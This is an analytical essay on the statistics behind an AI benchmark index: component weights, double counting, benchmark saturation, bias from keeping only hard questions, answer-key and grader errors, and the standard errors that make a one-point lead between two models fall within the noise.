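Without correlation, Y has four times the effective weight of X despite having a third of the nominal weight. If X correlates strongly with the rest of the index, its effective weight overtakes Y's. But a publisher could then drop X and few models would change places, because X mostly repeats what the rest of the index already measures. Effective weight describes how closely the index follows a component, not how much the ranking would change without it.

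Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure each component's main effect, because an effective weight can be negative and captures only linear relationships. The main effect is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if every unit had the same score on that component. If components are correlated, the main effects can add up to more than 1.

In one example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, intending them to be equally important. If the three scores are uncorrelated and the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of the other two, publications have a main effect of 0.78 and the others have 0.016 each, a ratio of 49 to 1.

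The same thing happened in published rankings. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% and a main effect of about 0.20, while the recruiters' review had a nominal weight of 10% and a main effect of 0.54.

A publisher can even out the spreads by using z-scores, but the components will still be correlated. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because of these correlations, no set of non-negative weights could have given the components their declared relative importance in most of the cases they studied. AI benchmarks also tend to correlate, so I expect an index publisher would have similar trouble giving each benchmark its intended importance.

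### Double counting

Correlation is a particular concern when two benchmarks test the same ability. In a second version of the dean's example, all three scores have the same variance, but teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7. Their main effects are 0.66 each, against 0.23 for publications. By this measure, publications count for about a third as much as teaching, even though the formula gives them equal weight.

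The Artificial Analysis index double-counts factual knowledge in this way. AA-Omniscience tests it directly, and half of HLE-Diamond's questions test it too. According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, but Opus 5.5 led 58% to 50% on the knowledge half. Its 0.4-point index lead from HLE-Diamond therefore comes entirely from knowledge, though someone reading the category table might mistake it for a lead in difficult reasoning.

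Command-line work also counts in two categories, through Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Coding and Terminal-Bench-Science in Science. Both benchmarks use the mini-swe-agent harness and all-or-nothing scoring, and together they make up 25% of the index. A model that handles this harness badly would lose points in both categories.

Artificial Analysis also uses one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, to grade GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which have a combined weight of 30%. If Luna were too lenient towards answers written in a certain style, all three scores would be affected by the same error.

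Some overlap between tests is useful. Two tests of the same ability have partly independent random errors, so averaging them gives a steadier result than relying on one. Splitting a 20% coding weight between two coding tests does no harm. It becomes a problem if the publisher gives the second test another 20%, because coding then rises to 40% without anyone having decided that it should.

### Equal weights per benchmark or per category

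If every benchmark had the same weight, a category's share of the index would depend on how many benchmarks it contains. Each of the nine benchmarks in v5.0 would get 11.1%, and Knowledge Work would make up a third of the index because it has three benchmarks while the other categories have two each. If the publisher added three more coding tests, Coding's share would rise from 22% to 42%.

When categories are weighted equally, each category's total weight is fixed, so a new coding test takes its weight from the other coding tests. The drawback is that each test in a crowded category counts for less. Artificial Analysis weights its four categories equally but doesn't divide each category's weight evenly among its tests.

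| | Actual weight in v5.0 | Equal weight per benchmark | Equal weight per category, divided evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work in total | 25% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Each other category | 25% | 22.2% | 25% |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 11.1% | 12.5% |

Opus 5.5's minimum lead over Astra on AA-Briefcase is worth 1.1 index points with the actual weights, 0.8 with equal weights per benchmark and 0.6 with the last scheme. Its deficit on the physics problems would grow from 1.1 points to 1.2 or 1.4 under the alternative schemes. Both alternatives would have been worse for Opus 5.5 on these two benchmarks, although they sound neutral.

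### Reasons for choosing weights

Artificial Analysis describes its index as a measure of capabilities "across tasks reflecting real-world usage today". Weighting by economic use makes sense for buyers, who care about the work they would pay for. In v4.1 (June 2026), the largest weight, 20%, went to GDPval-AA v2, which consists of tasks from 44 occupations (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The current weights are hard to derive from economic use. Forty research-level physics problems have twice the weight of 657 office workflows, though surely far more companies need the workflows. GDPval-AA's weight fell from 20% in June to zero in October, and the mix of work in the economy can hardly have changed that much in four months. Even a perfect estimate of average use would fit few buyers, since a law firm and a software company need different things.

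When it announced v4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) also said it was putting more weight on held-out tests, partly to prevent gaming. In v5.0, the benchmarks with private tasks or answers are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience. Their weights add up to the 60% that Artificial Analysis reports.

A test being private is a good reason to trust its scores, but it has little to do with how much the skill matters. Moving weight to private tests also moves it to whatever those tests measure. Favoring trustworthy scores can therefore conflict with weighting skills by importance, since GDPval-AA covers a wide range of paid work but uses a public dataset. Outsiders also have a harder time finding mistakes in private tests, and mistakes do occur. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience for v5.0. It publishes sample tasks for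 AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase, which helps somewhat. It also designed both benchmarks, which together make up 30% of the index.

Publishers also favour difficult tests, because easy ones no longer separate the best models. This can act as a strong hidden weight, as the physics component shows. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40, having removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. If Opus 5.5 and Astra would both solve those 30 every time, their scores on the full set would be about 78% and 84%. Their gap would be 6.3 points instead of 11, and Astra's advantage in the index would be 0.6 points instead of 1.1. Removing the easy problems would then have the same effect on this gap as raising the component's weight from 10% to 17.5%.

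The harder subset is more informative for ranking the top models. But a buyer's work usually includes easy tasks too, and a new model's score would not drop if it failed some of the 30 removed problems. Difficulty is also a poor measure of value, since a very hard task can be useful to almost no one.

Publishers usually choose equal weights when they have no strong view about what matters most. Equal weights are simple to explain and leave less room to adjust the weighting until a favoured model wins. Paruolo and colleagues still consider them a value judgement. In their example, the Human Development Index, someone had to choose the three dimensions and decide that they matter equally.

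Even when every category has equal weight, the results of an AI index depend on how the publisher defines the categories. Suppose Artificial Analysis merged Coding and Science, gave each of the three resulting categories a third of the index, and split the merged category's weight evenly between Coding and Science. Science's weight would fall from 25% to 16.7%, and Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 in Science would add 1.1 index points instead of 1.7.

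## How saturated benchmarks make leaders look equal

The gap between two models' scores on a component benchmark depends on how hard the tasks are for them as well as how good the models are. If both solve almost every task, the better one can lead by only a few tasks. Saturated benchmarks therefore shrink the index gap between the best models, even if one is clearly more capable.

### The logistic curve

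Test theory often uses a logistic curve for the probability that a model solves a task:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, both in units called logits. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. An extra 0.5 logits of ability always multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65, but the gain in percentage points depends on the model's initial success rate.

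| Weaker model's pass rate | Pass rate with 0.5 logits more ability | Difference in points | Index points at 10% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Suppose two models score 95% and 97% on a benchmark with a nominal weight of 10%. The benchmark adds 9.5 points to one model's index score and 9.7 to the other's, a difference of only 0.2 points. Which model leads then depends almost entirely on the other 90% of the index.

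Suppose an index has ten components with equal weights, and one model is 0.5 logits better than another on each. If the weaker model scores 50% on every component, the index gap is 12.2 points. If four components become so easy that the weaker model scores 95% on them, the gap falls to 8.1 points.

The small difference at the top can still matter to a buyer. A company that runs 10,000 jobs a month would see 500 failures with a model that succeeds 95% of the time and about 310 with the better model. That is 38% fewer failures, compared with 24% fewer when the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time.

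Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the overall score also depends on the proportion of each. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes how real progress can barely raise a score when a test has few hard questions. For example, if two models do equally well on easy questions but solve 30% and 50% of the hard ones, their scores differ by one point on a test where 5% of the questions are hard and by eight points where 40% are.

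### Tests that are too hard

A test can't separate models if they all pass or all fail it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) measures how well a question separates models by multiplying the share of models that solve it by the share that don't. The result is highest, at 0.25, when half the models solve the question, and zero when all or none do.

Models initially scored very low on CritPt, the physics benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presented 71 unpublished research challenges written by more than 50 physicists, who considered them comparable to warm-up exercises for junior graduate students. GPT-5 at high effort scored 5.7% without tools, and most other models scored close to zero.

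CritPt entered the index with v4.0 in January 2026. GPT-5.2 then scored 11.6%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.6%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The seven-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is about one logit on the logistic curve. The same difference in ability would produce a 23-point gap on a test where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50%. At the 6% weight that CritPt had in v4.1, the seven-point gap equals 0.4 index points, and a 23-point gap would equal 1.4.

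Several models solved no challenges, so they tied at zero even if their abilities differed. Zhu and colleagues had also split the challenges into 190 smaller checkpoints, on which models did better. Checkpoint scores could have separated some of the weaker models, but the index counts only full challenges.

Models can improve on a benchmark where they once scored near zero. The best CritPt score had reached 30.6% by May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page with 35.7%. The current index uses hard problems from a revised version, CritPt v2, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72% in October. Models can run code on v2 but not in Artificial Analysis' runs of the original. Tools probably explain part of the difference in scores, since Zhu and colleagues found that code and web search raised GPT-5 from 5.7% to 12.6%.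 The revised problems may explain some of the rest.

### Ceilings below 100%

Errors in the answer key lower the score a perfect model can get. If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong and no model gives those wrong answers, a perfect model scores 90%. Two models that would score 98% and 94% with a correct key get 88.2% and 84.6%. A reader might think the leader still has almost 12 points to gain, when it has less than two.

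Wrong answer keys can also create false gaps between models. A model that has seen the official answers in training may reproduce the wrong ones. If it does so on half of the faulty questions in this example, it gains five points over an equally capable model.

*ASyMOB* (2025) cites estimates that up to 5–10% of items in existing mathematical benchmarks have labelling or formatting errors. In one of its examples, a stray comma turns the official answer "½√x" into "½, √x", so an automatic grader would reject the correct expression.

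*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a check of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the predecessor of HLE-Diamond. The checkers verified 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. After the corrections, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. Humanity's Last Exam had a 12% weight in v4.1 of the index, so a rise of 7 to 10 points would have added about one point to a model's index score.

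Grader mistakes have the same effect as a wrong answer key. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models for v4.1.1 in August, scores rose slightly. For v4.2 in September, it corrected answer keys in AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure in SciCode, a scientific coding test.

### How common saturation is

The most systematic study is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who analysed 60 text benchmarks. They started from 190 that appeared in 61 reports by model developers, filtered these, and added others from research papers. For each benchmark they compared the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

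$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

*SE* estimates how large a difference chance alone would typically produce. The saturation index *S* is close to 1 when the differences between the top five models are small enough to be due to chance, and close to 0 when the models are well separated. *S* was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

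| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| Math-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The formula measures how tightly the leaders' scores cluster, wherever they fall on the scale. Math-500's top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which is saturation in the usual sense, but LiveBench's leaders clustered at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call clustering like LiveBench's stagnation, and a better generation of models could end it.

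The count of 29 also depends on a generous allowance for noise. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions as a test's effective size, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the analysis. The 500 questions of Math-500 therefore count as about 22. With all 500, the same formula would give Math-500 an index of 0.14. When they used full test sizes in a sensitivity check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, but the order of the benchmarks by saturation changed little. That order seems safer to rely on than the statement that nearly half are saturated.

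Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, because *SE* shrinks as the number of questions grows. Of the tests older than five years, 54.5% were saturated, against 42.9% of those released in the past two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, though the sample included only four private tests. Moving an index to private tests may prevent some cheating, but this result gives little reason to expect them to stay useful much longer than public ones.

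Benchmarks also saturate at different times. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which follows the best scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025, describes the result as a moving battery of tests. So even if an index keeps the same components, the ones that separate the leaders change over time.

Models with equal scores on a saturated test can still differ in how they solve it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment that simulated saturation using only tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. Language models compared transcripts of correct solutions by newer and older models, and the researchers used these judgements to predict the newer models' ability on harder tasks. The squared error was 5.3 times lower than with a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This baseline was easy to beat because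 it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat it in four of ten periods and underestimated the first reasoning models. The method works best with full reasoning traces, which many companies don't release.

### Components retired as saturated

Artificial Analysis mostly deals with saturation by replacing components. It retired five as saturated in 2026:

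| Removed | Component | Scores of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| January, v4.0 | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.2 96.9%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.7% |
| | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview 90.1% |
| | LiveCodeBench (competition coding) | Top five within 3.9 points, according to Akhtar and colleagues |
| June, v4.1 | IFBench (following instructions) | Not given at removal |
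| September, v4.2 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Not given at removal; top five of 2025 at 82.9–87.7%, according to Akhtar and colleagues |

AIME 2025 is the clearest case. It has 30 problems, so the 0.2-point gap between the two leaders is about 6% of one problem. At a 10% weight, that gap would add 0.02 points to the difference between their index scores. The two models may have been close in mathematical ability, but the test was too saturated to show a larger difference if there was one.

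MMLU-Pro looks less saturated, with a top score of 90.1%, but if 5% of its answer key were wrong, the leader would have only about five points left to gain. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* adds that test questions may have leaked into training data and that developers may have tuned models to the tests. Either would raise scores towards the ceiling without a matching gain in ability. The January revision was also meant to move the index towards work that people are paid to do. VentureBeat reported that top scores fell from 73 to about 50 as harder tests replaced those on which models scored near full marks.

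Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its index on 16 June because it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently", but still runs it separately. It also replaced two agentic tests with harder versions to separate models better. On 4 September, it removed GPQA Diamond, which had a 6% weight in v4.1. At that weight, a five-point difference between two leaders on the test would have changed the gap between their index scores by only 0.3 points.

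The timing of these removals is a judgement call. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches. GPQA Diamond may therefore have been compressing the gaps between leaders for some time before it was removed. (Latent-ability scales such as the one by Ho and colleagues can keep a saturated test without this compression, because they estimate each benchmark's difficulty along with the models' abilities.)

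### Keeping only the hard questions

A publisher can also keep a benchmark and remove its easy questions. Artificial Analysis did this with the 30 CritPt v2 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. All seven models got the same credit for those problems, so removing them loses no information about which of the seven is better. Artificial Analysis also filtered saturated questions out of AA-Omniscience v1.1, so the choice of questions in components with a combined weight of 25% now depends on which questions were easy for earlier models.

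Comparing a new model with the models used to select the questions is difficult, partly because of luck. According to The Decoder, CritPt scores fell sharply when models had to solve a problem in four out of five attempts, so success varied a lot between attempts. A publisher that keeps questions because models failed them will keep some on which the models were just unlucky. Those models' scores on these questions will tend to rise in new attempts, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

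Suppose each of the seven models has a 97% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. The chance that all 35 attempts succeed is 0.97<sup>35</sup>, or 34%, so about two in three such problems would stay in the hard subset. The seven models would average 95.4% on these problems if scored on the same attempts used to select them, while an equally good new model would average 97%. With only one attempt per model, the seven would average 84%, and the new model would seem 13 points better. Using five attempts per model therefore removes most of this bias. Retesting the seven models on the retained problems would remove the rest.

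The other reason is that the selection keeps problems that only one panel model finds hard, but cannot identify those that only a model outside the panel finds hard. This would be true even if models gave the same answers every time. Suppose models G and H both score 60% on 35 of the problems. Another five stay in the subset only because G, which was on the panel, solves them 80% of the time. H, released later, always solves them. G then scores 62.5% and H scores 65%, a lead of 0.25 index points at a 10% weight. H may struggle with five of the 30 removed problems, but those no longer count.

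Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves a stricter version of this for tests that keep questions which few panel models solve. A panel model's answer affects the selection only when the other models' answers leave a question on the borderline. The question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. The model's own answers therefore can't raise its score on the retained questions, as long as the same answers are used for selection and scoring. The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, so it doesn't fully carry over to CritPt's five attempts, where a problem solved four times out of five can raise a model's average, as it did for G.

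Li also measured the effect on BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by keeping only tasks that fewer than half the models on a randomly drawn panel solved. On an eight-model panel, a member scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With 96 models, the penalty was 0.39 points. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the same models on answers to differently worded prompts, which hadn't been used to select the tasks. Panels dominated by one model family also slightly disadvantaged other models from that family that weren't on the panel. These figures don't show how large CritPt v2's bias is, because its rule is much more lenient and keeps a problem if any panel model fails a single attempt.

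A closer parallel is *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which keeps the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models got wrong. Its developers repeatedly selected questions using six of the models and tested the seventh on them. The held-out models ranked in the same order as on the full set, and those in the middle of the field scored within 3% of the panel's average. However, a model outside the panel scored 72.0% on the full set, 1.2 points below the panel's average, and 59.0% on the retained questions, 1.1 points above it. This 2.3-point shift in the outside model's favour is consistent with the selection effect, but it comes from only one model. At a 10% weight, it would add 0.2 index points, which would matter only if two models were nearly tied.

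*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) reports a rank correlation above 0.9 between two versions of a code-security benchmark built with different sets of models. It also reports no sign that models did better on the version they had helped to build. This is weaker evidence about hard subsets, because the models in this study generated the tasks, while hard subsets are made up of tasks that models failed.

Selecting hard questions also concentrates errors in the answer key, because models tend to fail a question whose official answer is wrong. If three of CritPt v2's 70 answers were wrong, all three would probably survive the selection. They would make up 7.5% of the subset, compared with 4.3% of the full set, and a model that answered every question correctly would score only 92.5% on the subset. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives an extreme example from image recognition, where human checks suggest that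 about 41% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard have wrong labels.

Models' results can help find such errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious questions on seven benchmarks. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Checking only the questions that models fail is less thorough because it misses errors in the answer key that every model reproduces, as *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) acknowledges. The CritPt team revised its problems for v2, and because the index includes only 40, experts could check each one by hand.

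## When a one-point gap is within the noise

CritPt v2 has 40 physics problems, few enough for experts to check by hand but too few to measure a model precisely. A model that can solve 61% of all such problems would typically score almost eight points above or below that on one attempt at each of 40 random ones. At CritPt v2's 10% weight, that error shifts the index by 0.8 points, nearly as much as Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead at the launch of v5.0.

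### Runs, tasks and graders

An index score contains random error from the run, the choice of tasks and the grader. A model's answers vary, so running the same tasks again gives a slightly different score. The tasks are a small selection of those the publisher could have used, and another selection would suit some models better. The grader makes mistakes that another grader might avoid. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between runs "prediction noise" and the variation between selections of tasks "data noise".

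Prediction noise alone can be large. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of "less than ±1%" for v4.2 of its index, based on more than ten repeats of every dataset on certain models. Such repeats measure how much scores vary between runs, but not how they would change with different tasks, a different grading model or different weights. Artificial Analysis's methodology page for v5.0.1 gives no interval for the index as a whole. The old estimate may not apply to v5, which relies more on small benchmarks.

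Intervals for single benchmarks also need careful reading. Artificial Analysis publishes 95% intervals for its AA-Briefcase ratings. For Code2Video-AA, a separate test of designing videos in code, it says the interval reflects the sampling of comparisons but not variation across tasks or repeated runs. Epoch AI, which runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, plots one standard error on either side of the score. This range is about half as wide as a 95% interval, so two models whose ranges don't overlap may still be statistically tied.

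### The standard error of the index

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If every answer is either right or wrong, a pass rate *p* on *n* questions has the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a weighted average of components with independent errors, the standard error is

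$$SE(I) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \, SE_j^2}$$

This table applies both formulas to GPT-6 Astra under v5.0, excluding AA-Briefcase and counting one pass-or-fail attempt per task. It uses the launch scores from Artificial Analysis where available. The scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf date from September. The physics score comes from a run at high effort, and the AA-Omniscience scores are assumed.

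| Component | Weight | Tasks | Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 63 | 5.8 | 0.87 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 72 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 42 | 4.3 | 0.64 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 59.1 | 6.1 | 0.61 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 31 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 64 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
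| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 68.5 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | 3,000 | 50 (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 5% | about 1,500 not answered correctly | 50 (assumed) | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| **Together** | | | | | **1.5** |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squares in the last column. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about ±2.9 points, so the interval for Astra's score of 57 is about 54 to 60. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a standard error of 1.5. Its missing scores hardly affect that figure, because *p*(1−*p*) stays between 0.21 and 0.25 when the pass rate *p* is between 30% and 70%.

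The top four rows have only 308 tasks and half of the weight, but they produce about 95% of the variance. HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience have 4,000 questions and a quarter of the weight, and produce less than 2%. Artificial Analysis would improve the index's precision far more by adding science workflows than by adding exam questions.

AA-Briefcase would probably add little to the total error, because converting its wide Elo range to index points shrinks errors as well as gaps between models. Even a standard error of 50 Elo points would equal less than 0.4 index points and would raise the total error only from 1.46 to 1.51.

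That component's 91 tasks come from only four scenarios, and tasks within a scenario share files and background. A model that misunderstands one simulated business could fail many of them together, so the 91 tasks give less information than 91 unrelated ones would. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual correction tends to give standard errors that are too small when there are few groups, and proposes using an estimate of the variation between sources from outside the evaluated set.

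### Repeats, partial credit and temperature

Artificial Analysis runs five of the nine benchmarks three or five times per task. Miller's formula for the variance of a score shows how much this helps:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here *x* is the model's chance of solving a task, which varies from task to task, *σ*² is the variance of a single attempt at a task, and *K* is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, three runs reduce the variance by 44% and five runs by 53%. Astra's standard error then falls from 1.5 to 1.1 index points.

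The even spread is a convenient assumption. If a model always solved some tasks and always failed the others, repeated runs would add no information and the standard error would stay at 1.5. If it had the same chance of success on every task, the standard error would be about 0.8.

Partial credit also reduces the standard error. Suppose a model scores zero on 40% of FrontierCode tasks and 77% on each of the others. Its average is 46%, the same as if it had fully passed 46% of all the tasks and failed the rest, but its standard error is 3.3 points instead of 4.3. The standard errors in the table are therefore somewhat too high for FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA.

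Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, can make its score more stable without making it more precise. Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for models without reasoning and usually 0.6 for reasoning models. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At zero, a model always gets a true/false question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. Repeated runs then agree, but results differ more from question to question. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove.

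### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard tasks, so much of the luck in the selection affects both scores equally. A paired comparison uses this by analysing the difference between the models on each task. Suppose models A and B each try 100 tasks once:

| | B solves the task | B fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 54 | 9 |
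| A fails the task | 1 | 36 |

Model A scores 63% and model B scores 55% on the same 100 tasks, with standard errors of 4.8 and 5.0 points. If the results are treated as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the gap is 6.9 points and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −5.6 to 21.6 points, so B could be the better model. Comparing the models task by task shows that they have the same outcome on 90 tasks and that A wins nine of the other ten. The standard error of the gap then falls to 3.1 points and the interval runs from 2 to 14 points, which puts A ahead.

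Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is an even less sensitive test. By that rule, A would need a lead of 19 points, compared with 14 for the unpaired test and 6 for the paired one.

Miller gives a formula for the paired standard error that needs only the two separate standard errors and the correlation *ρ* between the models' scores on individual tasks:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B}$$

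Comparing two models' results task by task, known as pairing, helps more when the models agree more closely on which tasks are hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

The next table gives the uncertainty of the index gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra under increasingly favourable assumptions. It still leaves out AA-Briefcase. The last three rows assume that the models' chances of solving each task are evenly spread, and the third also assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the two models' chances.

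| What the calculation allows for | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated samples of tasks, one attempt each | 2.1 | ±4.1 |
| Unrelated samples of tasks, actual number of repeats | 1.5 | ±3.0 |
| Same tasks, actual number of repeats | 1.2 | ±2.3 |
| Variation between runs only | 1.0 | ±1.9 |

The one-point gap is within the noise in every row. It could be within the noise even with Artificial Analysis' own interval of ±1 point per score, because the gap between two independent scores would then have an interval of about ±1.4 points.

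The last row is enough for comparing how the models did on these particular tasks. Readers who want to know which model is better at this kind of work should use the third row, because the tasks are then a sample of that work. Experts chose the tasks rather than drawing them at random, so the sample is imperfect, but ignoring task selection altogether would be worse.

When a gap is within the noise, the higher-scoring model is still more likely to be the better one. If the gap has a standard error of 1.2 points, and with no other information, a one-point lead gives Opus 5.5 about an 80% chance of being the better model on work like this. That might be enough to choose Opus 5.5 if both models cost the same, but at launch it cost $10.04 per task and Astra cost $6.24.

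Under the assumptions of the third row, even unlimited repeat runs would leave an interval of ±1.3 points, because the same few hundred tasks would still represent all the others. For an 80% chance of confirming a true one-point gap, the index would need roughly ten times as many tasks, including about 400 physics problems. Outsiders doing a paired comparison also need results for each task, which they can't produce themselves when the tasks are private.

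A less demanding check would be to enter one model twice under different names. Any gap between the two entries must be noise, although the check shows only the variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

### What a new grader can change

Language models do at least part of the grading for components that make up 60% of v5.0.1. The other 40% relies on programmatic checks, test suites and the physicists' grading server.

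In August 2026, Artificial Analysis's v4.1.1 update made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three tests, replacing GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3 235B on AA-LCR and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience. The update also introduced a new version of 𝜏³-Banking, a customer-support test, which fixed some tasks and grading errors. Artificial Analysis reported that most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh effort gained 2.7. Claude Opus 5 stayed first with 63.

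The four affected benchmarks made up 44% of the index under Artificial Analysis's v4.1 weights, so Muse Spark 1.2 must have gained about six points on them on average. If the whole gain came from the banking test, which had a 14% weight, the model's score there would have risen by 19 points. Artificial Analysis didn't publish a breakdown, so the share due to the new graders is unknown. Either way, the model gained about two points or more relative to most of its competitors, twice the lead of Opus 5.5 over Astra in October.

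A grader that is equally strict with every model does little harm to a ranking, but one whose mistakes depend on the model can distort it. Suppose two models both answer 65% of HLE-Diamond correctly, but the grader accepts 98% of one model's correct answers and only 95% of the other's, perhaps because the models format their answers differently. The first model then leads by two points on the benchmark and 0.2 on the index.

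Adding questions doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates the uncertainty this adds. In its applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), it also shows that ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the sample grows, because they narrow around a number that the judge has shifted.

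Publishers can reduce grading errors by using several judges or human checks. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from different companies, and the same judge grades a given pass/fail check for every model tested. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examines ways to combine a language model's grades on a large set with human grades on a small part of it. The human grades show how the judge errs, so publishers can correct the average. To catch errors that affect only some of the tested models, they would need enough human grades for each one.

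### What rounding hides

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were tied at 57 after rounding in April 2026, under v4.0. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores to one decimal place as of 7 June, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2 and GPT-5.4 at 56.8. Qwen3.7 Max, at 56.6, also rounds to 57.

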